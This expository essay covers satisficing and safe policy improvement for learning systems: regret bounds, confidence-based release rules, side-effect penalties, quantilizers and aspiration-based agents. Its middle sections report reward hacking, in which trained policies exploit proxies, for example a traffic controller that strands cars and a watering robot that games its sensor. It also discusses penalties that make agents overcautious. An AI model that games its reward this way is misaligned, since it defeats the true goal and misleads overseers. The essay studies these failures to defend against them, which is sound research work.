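A learner whose objective is the highest total reward may do better if it doesn't try to follow the best arm at every step. Exploration is worthwhile only if the learner can use the results before they go out of date. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) applies this idea to stationary environments in which later rewards count for less. It measures regret against an arm within a distance D of the best, so the learner has no reason to keep exploring for tiny improvements.

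Min and Russo extend the idea to changing environments. They replace the best arm at each step with a simpler target, such as the best sequence with a limited number of switches, or one that keeps an arm until it is more than D worse than the best. Average regret per step against the chosen target is at most

√(Γ × I),

where I is the rate at which the learner must gain information about the environment to follow the target, and Γ limits the squared regret per unit of information.

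Suppose there are two arms, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a million steps divide into 1,000 stretches, each with a single best arm. The bound is about 0.186 per step for a learner that tries to follow every stretch and about 0.023 for one that aims for the best sequence with only 10 stretches. The simpler target therefore has the better guarantee if ignoring the other switches loses less than about 0.16 per step.

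In an extreme case, each arm's average reward has a permanent part and a part that fluctuates too fast for recent observations to help predict it. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that chooses each arm with the probability that it is currently the best, keeps exploring to learn fluctuations it cannot predict. Min and Russo's modified version explores only to learn the permanent part, and should do far better.

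These targets are closer to approximate optimising than to satisficing, so a service could meet one and still fall below the 22 minutes it needs.

### Choosing the least fragile option

Sometimes the problem is that the learner has wrong information about current conditions. A person with type 1 diabetes, for example, chooses an insulin dose after estimating the carbohydrate in a meal, and the estimate may be far off. Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, compare a reference distribution, which the learner assumes, with the true one. They define an action's fragility as the smallest k, at least zero, for which

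expected reward under P ≥ threshold − k × (distance between P and the reference)

holds for every possible distribution P. The learner chooses the action with the lowest fragility.

Suppose one recommender gets 25 minutes with the expected audience and loses 5 for each unit of shift in that audience, while another gets 23 and loses 2. If the largest possible shift is 1, they get 20 and 21 minutes in the worst case. With a threshold of 22, the second is preferable because its fragility is 1, compared with 2 for the first. Under info-gap theory, the first would be preferable because it meets the threshold up to a shift of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the second. Fragility also depends on performance beyond those shifts, which partly answers Sniedovich's objection that info-gap analysis is confined to the area near the estimate.

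Their algorithm, RoBOS, isn't given the rewards in advance. In each round, it estimates them optimistically, picks the action with the lowest estimated fragility, and uses the result to update its estimates. Saday and colleagues prove a bound on its shortfall against a relaxed standard, which is the threshold minus the product of the lowest fragility and the shift. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the shifts, and for very smooth reward functions it grows roughly as √T. The bound against the threshold itself has an extra term proportional to the sum of all the shifts. If the learner's information is always wrong by the same amount, its shortfall against the threshold can grow without limit, even if it is given every reward in advance.

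A simulation of insulin dosing set a target blood glucose level of 112.5 mg/dl, and RoBOS used a threshold that accepted anything within 10 mg/dl of it. A rival algorithm maximised the worst-case reward over an assumed range of shifts. It could do better than RoBOS when it was given the exact size of each shift, but did worse when the assumed shifts were too small or too large. The threshold is easier to specify in this case, because doctors already work with safe glucose ranges but rarely know the distribution of a patient's counting errors.

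### Change that the learner causes

The bounds for changing environments assume that the learner doesn't cause the changes. Min and Russo make this a formal condition, and in Zhang and colleagues' model each arm's average reward depends only on time. Deployed recommenders often violate this assumption.

In the simplest kind of performativity, the environment has no memory of earlier models, so each model's performative risk stays fixed. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe research that treats the models as arms of a bandit and measures regret against the performatively optimal one. With a finite set of models and a threshold on performative risk, this becomes an ordinary stationary bandit problem. Michel and colleagues' result then applies, so the total shortfall stays bounded if some model does better than the threshold.

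When the effects of deployment last, an arm's average depends on the learner's earlier choices. Existing results cover only restricted versions of this problem. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2025), in *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that regret against a reachable level can stay constant when actions affect the next state, but their proof requires the probabilities linking actions to later states and rewards to stay fixed.

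*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026) studies a learner whose choices use up a shared budget, such as a retailer that spends heavily on stock early on and has less money for later orders. The algorithm holds back part of the budget as a safety margin and tests a candidate mix of actions for both reward and spending. If the mix fails either test, the algorithm looks for another. The total shortfall from the threshold stays bounded if some affordable mix exceeds it. However, the learner's choices change only what it can still afford, and the average rewards stay the same.

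*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) combines drift with performativity, but measures regret against stable and optimal models that move over time, rather than against a threshold. No published bound on satisficing regret appears to cover the general case in which a learner's past choices shift the arms' average rewards.

The existing bounds may not help when an algorithm's own choices cause the changes. Suppose viewers tire of a recommender after about 10,000 batches, and its performance then stays below the threshold until the service has stopped using it for a while. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm would use G until it fell below the threshold, switch to H, and later switch back. Over a million batches, it would cause about 90 changes and lose roughly 45,000 minutes, and the number of changes would keep growing as it ran. A service that rotated its recommenders before viewers tired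 of them could avoid most of this loss, but it would first have to learn how viewers respond to its choices.

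## Improvement over a baseline as the target

A service that can't predict how viewers will respond to a new recommender can still compare it with the one it uses now. De Unánue and Sobrino make this kind of comparison their standard for models that inform decisions in government, public health and other institutions. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Deploying a model changes the system it describes, so the optimum moves as people look for it.
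2. The organisation can identify its current practice, which might be a manual rule, a bureaucratic process, an informal bias or inaction.
3. A model is therefore useful if it does better than current practice, whether or not a better model exists.

### Deployment can reverse a comparison

A moving optimum is hard to find, but checking whether a system beats a baseline takes only two scores. The result often still holds after a change that lowers both scores, such as the launch of a rival service.

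But deployment can change which of two models is better, as well as which model is best. In Miller and colleagues' example where retraining found the worst model, suppose the current model is θ = 10, with a loss of −25. On the data it produces, the retrained model θ = 7.5 has a loss of −28.1, so it seems to beat the baseline. Once deployed, its loss is −14.1, worse than the baseline's −25. The next retrained model, θ = 5.6, again looks better beforehand and does worse afterwards. A team could accept a long series of apparent improvements and end up close to θ = 0, the worst model.

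De Unánue and Sobrino anticipate the objection that deployment invalidates any earlier evaluation. They answer that institutions should look for performatively stable models, monitor them continuously and revise the objectives when necessary. Looking for stability does not help in this example because the worst model is the stable one. Monitoring would help because the team would see the loss rise from −25 to −14.1 and could restore the old model.

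### Identifying current practice

Organisations usually have some unwritten practices. A benefits office may have a rule for which cases to investigate first, but its staff may make exceptions that no document mentions. De Unánue and Sobrino see having to uncover such practices as an advantage of their approach, because it exposes informal biases and ad hoc rules. They add that many organisations resist this work because the results are often embarrassing. They also argue that without an explicit baseline, people can keep changing what they mean by a good enough model and so prevent any deployment.

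*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) addresses situations where nobody can state the current rule, so analysts must estimate it from past decisions. This estimate is least reliable for unusual cases, which may be the ones where a new model would act differently. An organisation should also measure how well its current practice works before replacing it, since it will collect little new data on that practice afterwards.

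The second premise is therefore reasonable for an office with a stable routine and good records. One example is the court service in a pretrial project that De Unánue and Sobrino cite, where the baseline was the service's existing way of prioritising cases. The premise is less convincing for a new product that replaces many different activities at once, such as a general-purpose chatbot.

### How much better, and by what measure

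Even if both premises hold, the target "better than the baseline" doesn't specify when a team should stop improving a model. If the baseline's score is fixed, the candidate with the largest margin over it also has the highest score. A team that maximises the margin is therefore optimising, and is as exposed to Goodhart's law as any other optimiser. To satisfice on improvement, the team would have to set a margin in advance and accept any candidate that reaches it.

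De Unánue and Sobrino don't give a margin, and they acknowledge that both the baseline and the threshold for improvement need formal definitions. A margin matters because replacing a system takes work and can introduce new faults. A gain of 0.1 valued minutes per visit may not justify the replacement.

They also argue that almost every institutional problem has several objectives. A candidate may reduce errors but treat one group of people less fairly, or be more accurate but too hard for staff to use. Someone must decide whether the candidate has to beat current practice on every measure or a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. Unambiguous desirability takes the stricter approach, because it requires every version of a person to like a policy at least as much as inaction.

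### Five baselines for one hospital

Whether a new model counts as an improvement can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose a hospital uses a model to list discharged patients for a nurse to phone, and the hospital counts how many patients in every 1,000 return within a month. If nurses followed a new model's list exactly, 195 in every 1,000 would return.

| Baseline | What it means here | Readmissions per 1,000 | Is 195 an improvement? |
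|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The rate three years ago, before the first model | 180 | No |
| Current practice | Nurses use the existing list and add patients who worry them | 190 | No |
| Previous model | Nurses follow the existing list exactly | 200 | Yes |
| Base policy | Nurses phone everyone over 75, as they once did | 205 | Yes |
| Inaction | Nobody phones anyone | 220 | Yes |

Current practice is the most useful of these baselines for deciding whether to replace the existing system, because it is what the hospital would give up. But the comparison should treat both models alike. If nurses would also add patients to the new model's list, the hospital should count the nurses' additions for both models, which might reverse the result.

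The other baselines measure different things. Comparing the model with inaction shows whether the calls are worth making. Comparing it with the previous model shows whether the latest change helped, but this baseline changes with every release, so a fixed base policy makes it easier to see what has happened over several releases. Comparing it with the starting state mixes the model's effects with drift. If the patients have aged, it may be impossible for any model to get back to 180.

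### What doing nothing means

Research on side effects uses baselines in another way. Instead of asking whether an agent scores higher than a baseline policy, it asks how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

task reward − β × (distance of the current state from the baseline state).

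The number β controls the strength of the penalty. Relative reachability, one of the distance measures, averages how much harder each possible state is to reach from the current state than from the baseline. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so it carries a larger penalty than moving the vase.

One paper compares three baseline states in small simulated worlds. In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. With that baseline, two of the three distance measures led the agent to do this, whereas an agent with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time.

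The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start. Under this baseline, the customer eats the sushi, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In another world, a vase is about to fall off the belt, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. With most versions of the penalty for such departures, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

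The stepwise inaction baseline is the situation that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalised only once for rescuing the vase, when it does so, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the method also projects both the actual situation and the baseline forward, assuming the agent does nothing more. This baseline avoided both kinds of bad behaviour.

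The stepwise baseline has its own difficulties. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that could knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the likely breakage when it opens the door, but closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty, even though the agent should close it. The paper concludes that no existing baseline prevents an agent from undoing its effects when that is harmful while allowing it to do so when that is helpful.

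For a deployed recommender, using the stepwise baseline is like comparing a new model with the previous one, because both start from a world that earlier choices have already changed. If earlier releases made viewers more impatient, a new release that leaves them equally impatient appears to have no effect. Comparing it with a world where the service had never deployed a recommender would count the increase in impatience, but nobody can observe that world.

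### Releasing a model only with enough evidence

An apparent improvement may be a matter of luck. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, call a learning algorithm safe if the probability that it returns a policy performing below a chosen level is at most δ. The user chooses both δ and the level, which can be the baseline's performance or a fixed threshold. Their procedure has three steps:

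1. Use a fifth of the available records to find one candidate policy.
2. Use the remaining records to calculate a lower confidence bound on its performance.
3. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the chosen level. Otherwise, report that there is no solution, in which case the organisation can keep what it has.

The test records must be separate from those used in the search, because a search through many candidates will tend to find one that looks good by chance. Testing even two candidates on the same data can double the risk of error.

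The records come from the old policy, so the method reweights them. If the old policy plays a clip 20% of the time and the candidate would play it 60% of the time, each record of that clip counts three times. The simplest of the paper's three lower bounds is then

average − t × standard deviation / √n,

where n is the number of test records and t is about 1.65 for 95% confidence when n is large.

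Suppose the current recommender yields 20 valued minutes per visit, and a candidate's reweighted records average 21 with a standard deviation of 12. With 100 records, the lower bound on the candidate's average is 19.0, which is below 20, so the service keeps the current recommender. With 900 records, the lower bound is 20.3, and the service can release the candidate.

This treats the figure of 20 as exact, but the baseline's performance is usually an estimate too. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) therefore uses a lower bound for the new policy and an upper bound for the deployed one. If the current recommender's 20 came from a separate set of 900 visits with a standard deviation of 9, its upper bound would be 20.5, and the candidate's 20.3 would fall short.

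*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) instead calculates one lower bound on the difference between the two policies. In this example, the bound is 0.18 minutes, so the candidate passes. A single bound is less strict because it doesn't combine the worst-case overestimate of the candidate with the worst-case underestimate of the baseline.

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. The method goes from one answer to several only if the lower bound on improvement is above zero.

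Another approach changes the baseline only where there is enough evidence. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) copies the baseline's behaviour for any combination of situation and action with too few records, and optimises the rest. A recommender built this way might change what it plays on weekday evenings, when it has many records, but keep the baseline's choices at 4 a.m., when it has few. With high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the baseline.

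Thomas and colleagues assume that the environment doesn't change, and they describe their guarantees as approximate when it does. Reweighting corrects for how often the old policy chose each clip, but it can't show how creators will change their videos after the release or how viewers will respond once every visit uses the new policy. The bound protects against sampling error but may miss these performative effects.

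### Reward hacking as doing worse than the base policy

Confidence bounds also don't protect against a bad proxy, since they can show only that watch time has risen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a baseline to define this problem. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and calls a measurable reward R̃ an r-correlated proxy for the true reward R if their correlation is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy produces. In other states and actions, the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount.

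Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on a proxy reward achieves a lower true reward than the base policy. For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. In a traffic simulator, though, a system trained only to maximise average speed stopped cars on the slip road, which let motorway traffic move freely but left the cars behind waiting indefinitely.

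Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement. Let J(π, R) be the average reward of policy π, with later steps discounted, and let σ be the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. The occupancy measure μ_π describes how often π reaches each combination of state and action. The theorem applies to any policy that never enters a combination the base policy never enters:

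[J(π, R) − J(π_base, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × { [J(π, R̃) − J(π_base, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √[(1 − r²) × χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base)] }.

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the base policy's. It equals the average of μ_π/μ_base − 1 over the new policy's states and actions, so it grows quickly when the new policy often does things the base policy rarely did.

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a part that doesn't. When both rewards are measured in units of their standard deviations, the second part has a variance of 1 − r² under the base policy. A change in behaviour of size χ² can raise the second part's average by at most √[(1 − r²) × χ²], so any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

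Suppose a base policy plays long clips 10% of the time, the proxy simply counts long clips, and its correlation with viewers' satisfaction is 0.6. A new policy plays long clips 40% of the time but chooses among them, and among the other clips, as before. Then

χ² = 0.3²/0.1 + 0.3²/0.9 = 1.

The proxy rises by one standard deviation, so true satisfaction rises by at least (1 − 0.8)/0.6, or a third of a standard deviation. If the new policy also changed its choice of other clips enough to raise χ² to 2, with no further gain in the proxy, the lower bound would fall to −0.22 standard deviations. Satisfaction might still rise, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

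Based on this theorem, Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies to maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². They tested several penalties in five simulated environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy only | Penalty on actions (KL) | Penalty on occupancy (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
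| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking in every environment. In the glucose simulator, the proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin. In the pandemic simulator, it left out the political downsides of restrictions. The tomato-watering robot could stand in a sprinkler that made every plant look watered. The chatbot's proxy was the score from a small model of human preferences, and a larger model's score stood in for the true reward.

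The KL penalty, the usual one for training chatbots, measures how much the policy's choices differ from the baseline's in each situation. In the glucose simulator, however, the cumulative effect of slightly smaller insulin doses was to push glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalising occupancy works better because it takes account of where the choices lead. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties on actions alone cannot guarantee an improvement. In standard chatbot training, each reply counts as a single step, so penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent, and the last two penalties differ only in whether they use KL or χ².

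For each penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues reported results at the strength that gave the highest true reward, but designers wouldn't normally know that strength. In the traffic simulator, the best χ² penalty gave a true reward of −1.15, while one a quarter as strong gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. If g is the gain in the proxy, in standard deviations, they show that the true gain is at least

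r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

In the example with long clips, this gives the exact gain of 0.6, compared with Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound of a third. The new method had better worst-case results than the original in all the main experiments. But Liu and colleagues note that there is still no principled way to choose r. They also warn that considering too many possible rewards can make a policy overly cautious.

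Neither bound accounts for performativity automatically. If viewers tire of long clips, each state has to include how tired they are, so that the occupancy measure reflects the shift towards tired viewers, who were rare under the base policy. If the designers leave tiredness out, the correlation they measured earlier may no longer hold, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

### Poor baselines

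If current practice is bad enough, almost any model will beat it. In the pandemic simulator, the χ² penalty in the table closed only 11% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, compared with 86% in the glucose simulator. Both results count as successes because both improve on the base policy. A weak base policy also makes reward hacking harder to detect, because a policy can exploit the proxy and still avoid being labelled as reward hacking if it does slightly better than the base policy.

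De Unánue and Sobrino could reply that people still benefit from a small improvement on a bad system. That is a good reason to replace the bad system, but not to stop looking for a better one. An organisation can make the target harder to meet by adding a fixed threshold or by comparing the model with an alternative that is easy to build, such as a simple rule. Starting from a better base policy also helps. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the base policy is close to the best possible and the bound on improvement isn't negative, the new policy is at least as close.

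### Preserving the status quo

Some methods for improving on a baseline also preserve its faults. For example, a bank that has never lent to people in a district has no repayment records for them. A method that copies the baseline when data are scarce will keep refusing them, so the bank will never get those records. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover a policy that starts lending there, because the base policy never does.

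De Unánue and Sobrino partly answer this by arguing that making current practice explicit lets people challenge it, and that the people responsible should keep revisiting the objectives. That helps if those people want to change the practice. The bank would still have to make some loans, perhaps in a small trial, to get the missing data, and accept a risk that a strict safety rule is designed to exclude.

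### Many small steps

In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), each accepted driving policy becomes the baseline for the next. The aim is steady improvement, but mistakes can accumulate. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the limit on the chance of at least one bad release in k rounds from 2δ to kδ, capped at 1, where δ is the limit for a single round. With δ at 5%, the limit is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after twenty, at which point it gives no protection. Keeping the total risk over twenty rounds to 5% would require a δ of 0.25% in each round and about three times as much data to confirm the same gain.

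Small losses also add up if the rule allows them. A service that accepts any new model at most 1% worse than the last, perhaps because the new one is cheaper to run, could be 18% worse after twenty releases.

Behaviour can shift a long way even if every release is a real improvement on the proxy. Suppose the service with 10% long clips limits χ² to 0.01 per release, measured against the previous model. The first release can raise the share to 13%, and the eighth can raise it to 42%. By then, χ² measured against the original policy is about 1.17. Keeping that policy as a second, permanent baseline would reveal the change, though someone would still have to decide whether it was acceptable.

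### Good models that fail the test

A strict rule will also reject some real improvements. Consider a candidate that is truly one minute better than a known baseline of 20 minutes, when results have a standard deviation of 12 minutes. It will pass a test at 95% confidence about a fifth of the time with 100 records, about half the time with 400, and 95% of the time with 1,600.

Some bounds are stricter than they need to be. Thomas and colleagues tested their most cautious bound on 100,000 simulated datasets at each of several sizes, and it never made an error, although the 95% confidence level allowed errors in 5% of cases. Their bootstrap bound, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, had an error rate close to 5%. In the experiments for *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, no release was worse than the policy it replaced, which suggests the rule could have been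 less strict.

Penalties for departing from inaction can also make an agent overcautious. Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually makes the world very different from how it would otherwise have been. A strong penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, while a weak one may allow serious harm along with harmless changes.

Collecting more data makes a confidence bound less conservative, but the data may go out of date before there is enough of it. A large video service can record 1,600 visits almost immediately. A hospital with 100 suitable patients a month and equally variable results would need 16 months, during which its patients and staff could change. If the hospital lowered the confidence level to 80%, the same improvement would pass about half the time after one month, but so would one in five candidates that were no better than current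 practice. The lower level may be reasonable if the hospital can quickly return to its old procedure, but not if the new model's effects would be hard to undo.

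## AI agents built to stop short of the maximum

A penalty for departing from a base policy keeps a system closer to that policy, but the system still chooses whichever action scores best after the penalty. Some AI safety researchers have proposed agents that don't look for the best-scoring action, in case the objective leaves out something important. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this risk with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

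### How a quantilizer works

The announcement introduces the quantilizer, a design by the institute's researcher Jessica Taylor. It needs a base distribution D, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted source of behaviour, such as a person doing the same job. The agent then takes three steps:

1. Rank the actions by their expected score on the objective.
2. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of D's probability, and discard the rest.
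3. Choose at random among the actions that remain, in proportion to their probability under D.

An engineer could approximate this by drawing 1,000 actions from D and picking one of the 100 highest-scoring ones at random, which gives a q of 0.1. When q is 1, the agent imitates D. As q approaches 0, the agent becomes a maximiser that can choose only actions that have nonzero probability under D.

MIRI calls quantilization a formal version of satisficing. But a satisficer accepts any action that scores above a fixed threshold, whereas a quantilizer picks from the top-scoring fraction of actions, so its cut-off depends on how the other actions score. If all the actions it chooses from are poor, a quantilizer still takes one of them.

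The design's main attraction is a limit on harm that the objective doesn't measure. Let H(a) be the unmeasured harm from action a, which is never negative. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q, then rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, multiplies each by at most 1/q:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Multiplying both sides by H(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[H] = Σ Q(a)H(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)H(a) = E_D[H] / q.

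If 1 in 10,000 of the base distribution's actions is harmful, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes harm at most once in 1,000 actions. It reaches that limit only if every harmful action is in the top-scoring tenth. If harmful actions are equally common among high-scoring actions and the rest, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000. A maximiser has no such limit, because it always chooses the top-scoring action, even if that action is harmful.

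Reducing q raises the score but also raises the limit on harm. Suppose the scores of D's actions follow a bell curve:

| q | Average score, in standard deviations above D's average | Highest possible harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | Every action |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the possible harm by ten but adds less to the score than the previous cut. *Embedded Agency* suggests working backwards from an acceptable level of risk. If the designers accept harm once in 2,000 actions, they should set q at 0.2.

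Taylor also proved that no other rule does better if the designers know nothing about the harm except its average under D. *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* treats this theorem as the most important part of the work. The theorem holds because any rule other than D takes some action more often than D does. If it takes an action t times as often, and all the harm comes from that action, the expected harm is t times that of D. For a given limit on t, the highest expected score comes from taking the best actions t times as often as D and never taking the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

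The KL penalty used in chatbot training doesn't give the same protection, because it limits the average departure from the base policy, not the departure for each action. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one harmful action from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 and lowers all the others slightly. Its KL divergence from D is about 0.6, compared with 2.3 for a quantilizer with q = 0.1, so it counts as much closer to D even though it takes the harmful action 1,000 times as often as D does.

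### When quantilizing is worthwhile

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compares quantilizing with imitating D and with maximising. True performance is the measured score plus an unmeasured part, and the average unmeasured loss under D is at most k. If the unmeasured part is never positive, a quantilizer's true performance is at least

E_Q[measured score] − k/q.

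For example, suppose D's actions score 10 points on average, the top tenth score 18, and k is 0.5. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees 18 − 5 = 13 points, while imitation guarantees 9.5. If k is 1, the quantilizer guarantees only 8 points and imitation guarantees 9, so imitation is the safer choice.

Unmeasured benefits weaken the guarantee because they can hide unmeasured harm. Suppose nine tenths of D's actions have a hidden benefit of 1 point, and the top tenth have a hidden loss of 14. The average net hidden loss is still 0.5, but the quantilizer keeps only the harmful actions, so its true performance is 18 − 14 = 4 points. Carey shows that if hidden benefits and losses can both be of any size, only imitation has a guarantee. If losses have a limit but benefits don't, either imitating or maximising gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

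Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a misleading proxy.

| Environment | Proxy | What the maximiser did | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car between two hills | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing | 901 |
| Hopping robot | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want | 380 |

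The quantilizers imitated only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. They did better than the maximiser in all three environments, but better than plain imitation, which copies every demonstration, in only one. In that environment, a hopping robot with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, while larger values of q made little difference. In the other two, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was pinball, the only environment of the three where the theory gives a guarantee.

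One possible reason is that the theory assumes access to D itself, while Carey's agents had only samples from it and learned to copy them only imperfectly. The top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games. A researcher who co-wrote *Risk-Averse AIs*, replying to a reader in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Repeated choices and stale base distributions

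The 1/q limit applies to a single choice. Suppose a harmful plan has four steps, and D takes the harmful option at each step one time in ten. D then completes the plan once in 10,000 attempts. If the harmful option has the highest score at every step, a quantilizer that uses q = 0.1 at each step will complete the plan every time. In general, n choices can multiply the probability of a sequence by as much as (1/q)^n, which is 10,000 here.

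Quantilizing once over whole plans would keep the limit at ten times D's rate, or 1 in 1,000. But the agent would have to evaluate complete plans in advance, which gets harder as plans get longer and the environment becomes less predictable. It could instead use a larger q at each step. To keep the overall factor at ten, q would have to be about 0.56 for four steps and 0.89 for twenty, which is close to imitating D.

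*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to the states an agent can reach rather than to its actions. The agent chooses at random among states whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ. If 200 states meet the threshold and at most 10 of them have false rewards, the agent has at most a 5% chance of choosing a false one, whereas a maximiser might go directly to one. The paper leaves open how an agent could adjust δ as it learns.

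The guarantee also depends on accurate information about D. Suppose the designers measured a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 last year, but the environment has since changed and the same actions now cause harm 1 time in 500. For q = 0.1, the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. The algorithm does not detect the change because it ranks actions by the objective, which leaves out the harm.

Performativity causes a different problem, because the derivation treats the harm from an action as fixed, however often the agent takes it. Suppose 1% of drivers leaving the concert normally choose the country road, which can carry 5% of them. If a navigation system quantilizes each driver's route with q = 0.1 and the country road scores highest, it will send 10% of drivers that way. The road has no delay at 1%, so the derivation implies none at 10%, but the road jams because that is twice the traffic it can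 carry.

Retraining can also weaken the guarantee. If a team replaces the base distribution D with the quantilizer's own behaviour after each release and uses q = 0.5, seven releases can raise the harm rate to 128 times the original. Keeping the original D avoids this, but D then becomes increasingly out of date.

### Agents that aim for a target

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have worked on aspiration-based agents, which try to hit a target value or range and don't necessarily treat more of the measured quantity as better. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes the simplest version, in which the expected total of one quantity must equal a given number. A satisficer that needs at least 20 apples could buy as many as possible, but an agent whose expected total must equal 20 could not.

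In the main example, a household robot shops for apples. The household eats 21 a week and wants 5 in reserve, so if it has x apples left, it sets the target at 21 + (5 − x). A shortfall one week therefore raises the next week's target.

A smaller version shows how the algorithm works. The robot can walk to the market, take public transport, which reaches the market in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. The target is 2.5 apples. The robot first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that each action allows, then finds the value in each range nearest to the target.

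| Action | Possible expected totals | Value nearest to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take public transport | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

The agent next picks one action whose value is at or below the target and another whose value is at or above it, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities set so that the average value equals the target. If the two actions are staying at home and walking, it walks with probability 5/6, because 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. After walking, it buys one pack.

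If the robot picks public transport instead, it has to turn its current target into a target for the next step. The current target, 2.5, lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot reaches the market, where the range is 3 to 6, its new target is a quarter of the way along that range, or 3.75. It meets this target by buying one pack three quarters of the time and two packs otherwise. Since it reaches the market only two thirds of the time, the expected total is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

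This provably works whenever the target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct. If the model is out of date and the transport has only a one-in-three chance of arriving in time, the same plan yields 1.25 apples on average.

Hitting a target on average isn't enough for safety. An agent could get the right expected total by maximising with some probability and minimising the rest of the time. Asked to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level, it might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming, with the odds weighted to give the right expected temperature. The algorithm can avoid such extremes by choosing intermediate actions where they exist, but its basic guarantee doesn't limit how much the results vary.

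*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The target becomes a set of acceptable combinations, such as any mix of ten apples and oranges that costs at most one euro per piece. The quantities can also be probabilities of events, so a designer might ask for at least a 95% chance of delivering a parcel and at most a 1% chance of damaging it.

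Finding every achievable combination would take too much computation, so for d quantities, the agent works out the results of d + 1 reference policies and considers only mixtures of them. After each step, it moves the target set to fit what is still achievable and shrinks it if necessary. With a single quantity, the reference policies are the ones that maximise and minimise it, so the agent still calculates the maximum even though it doesn't aim for it.

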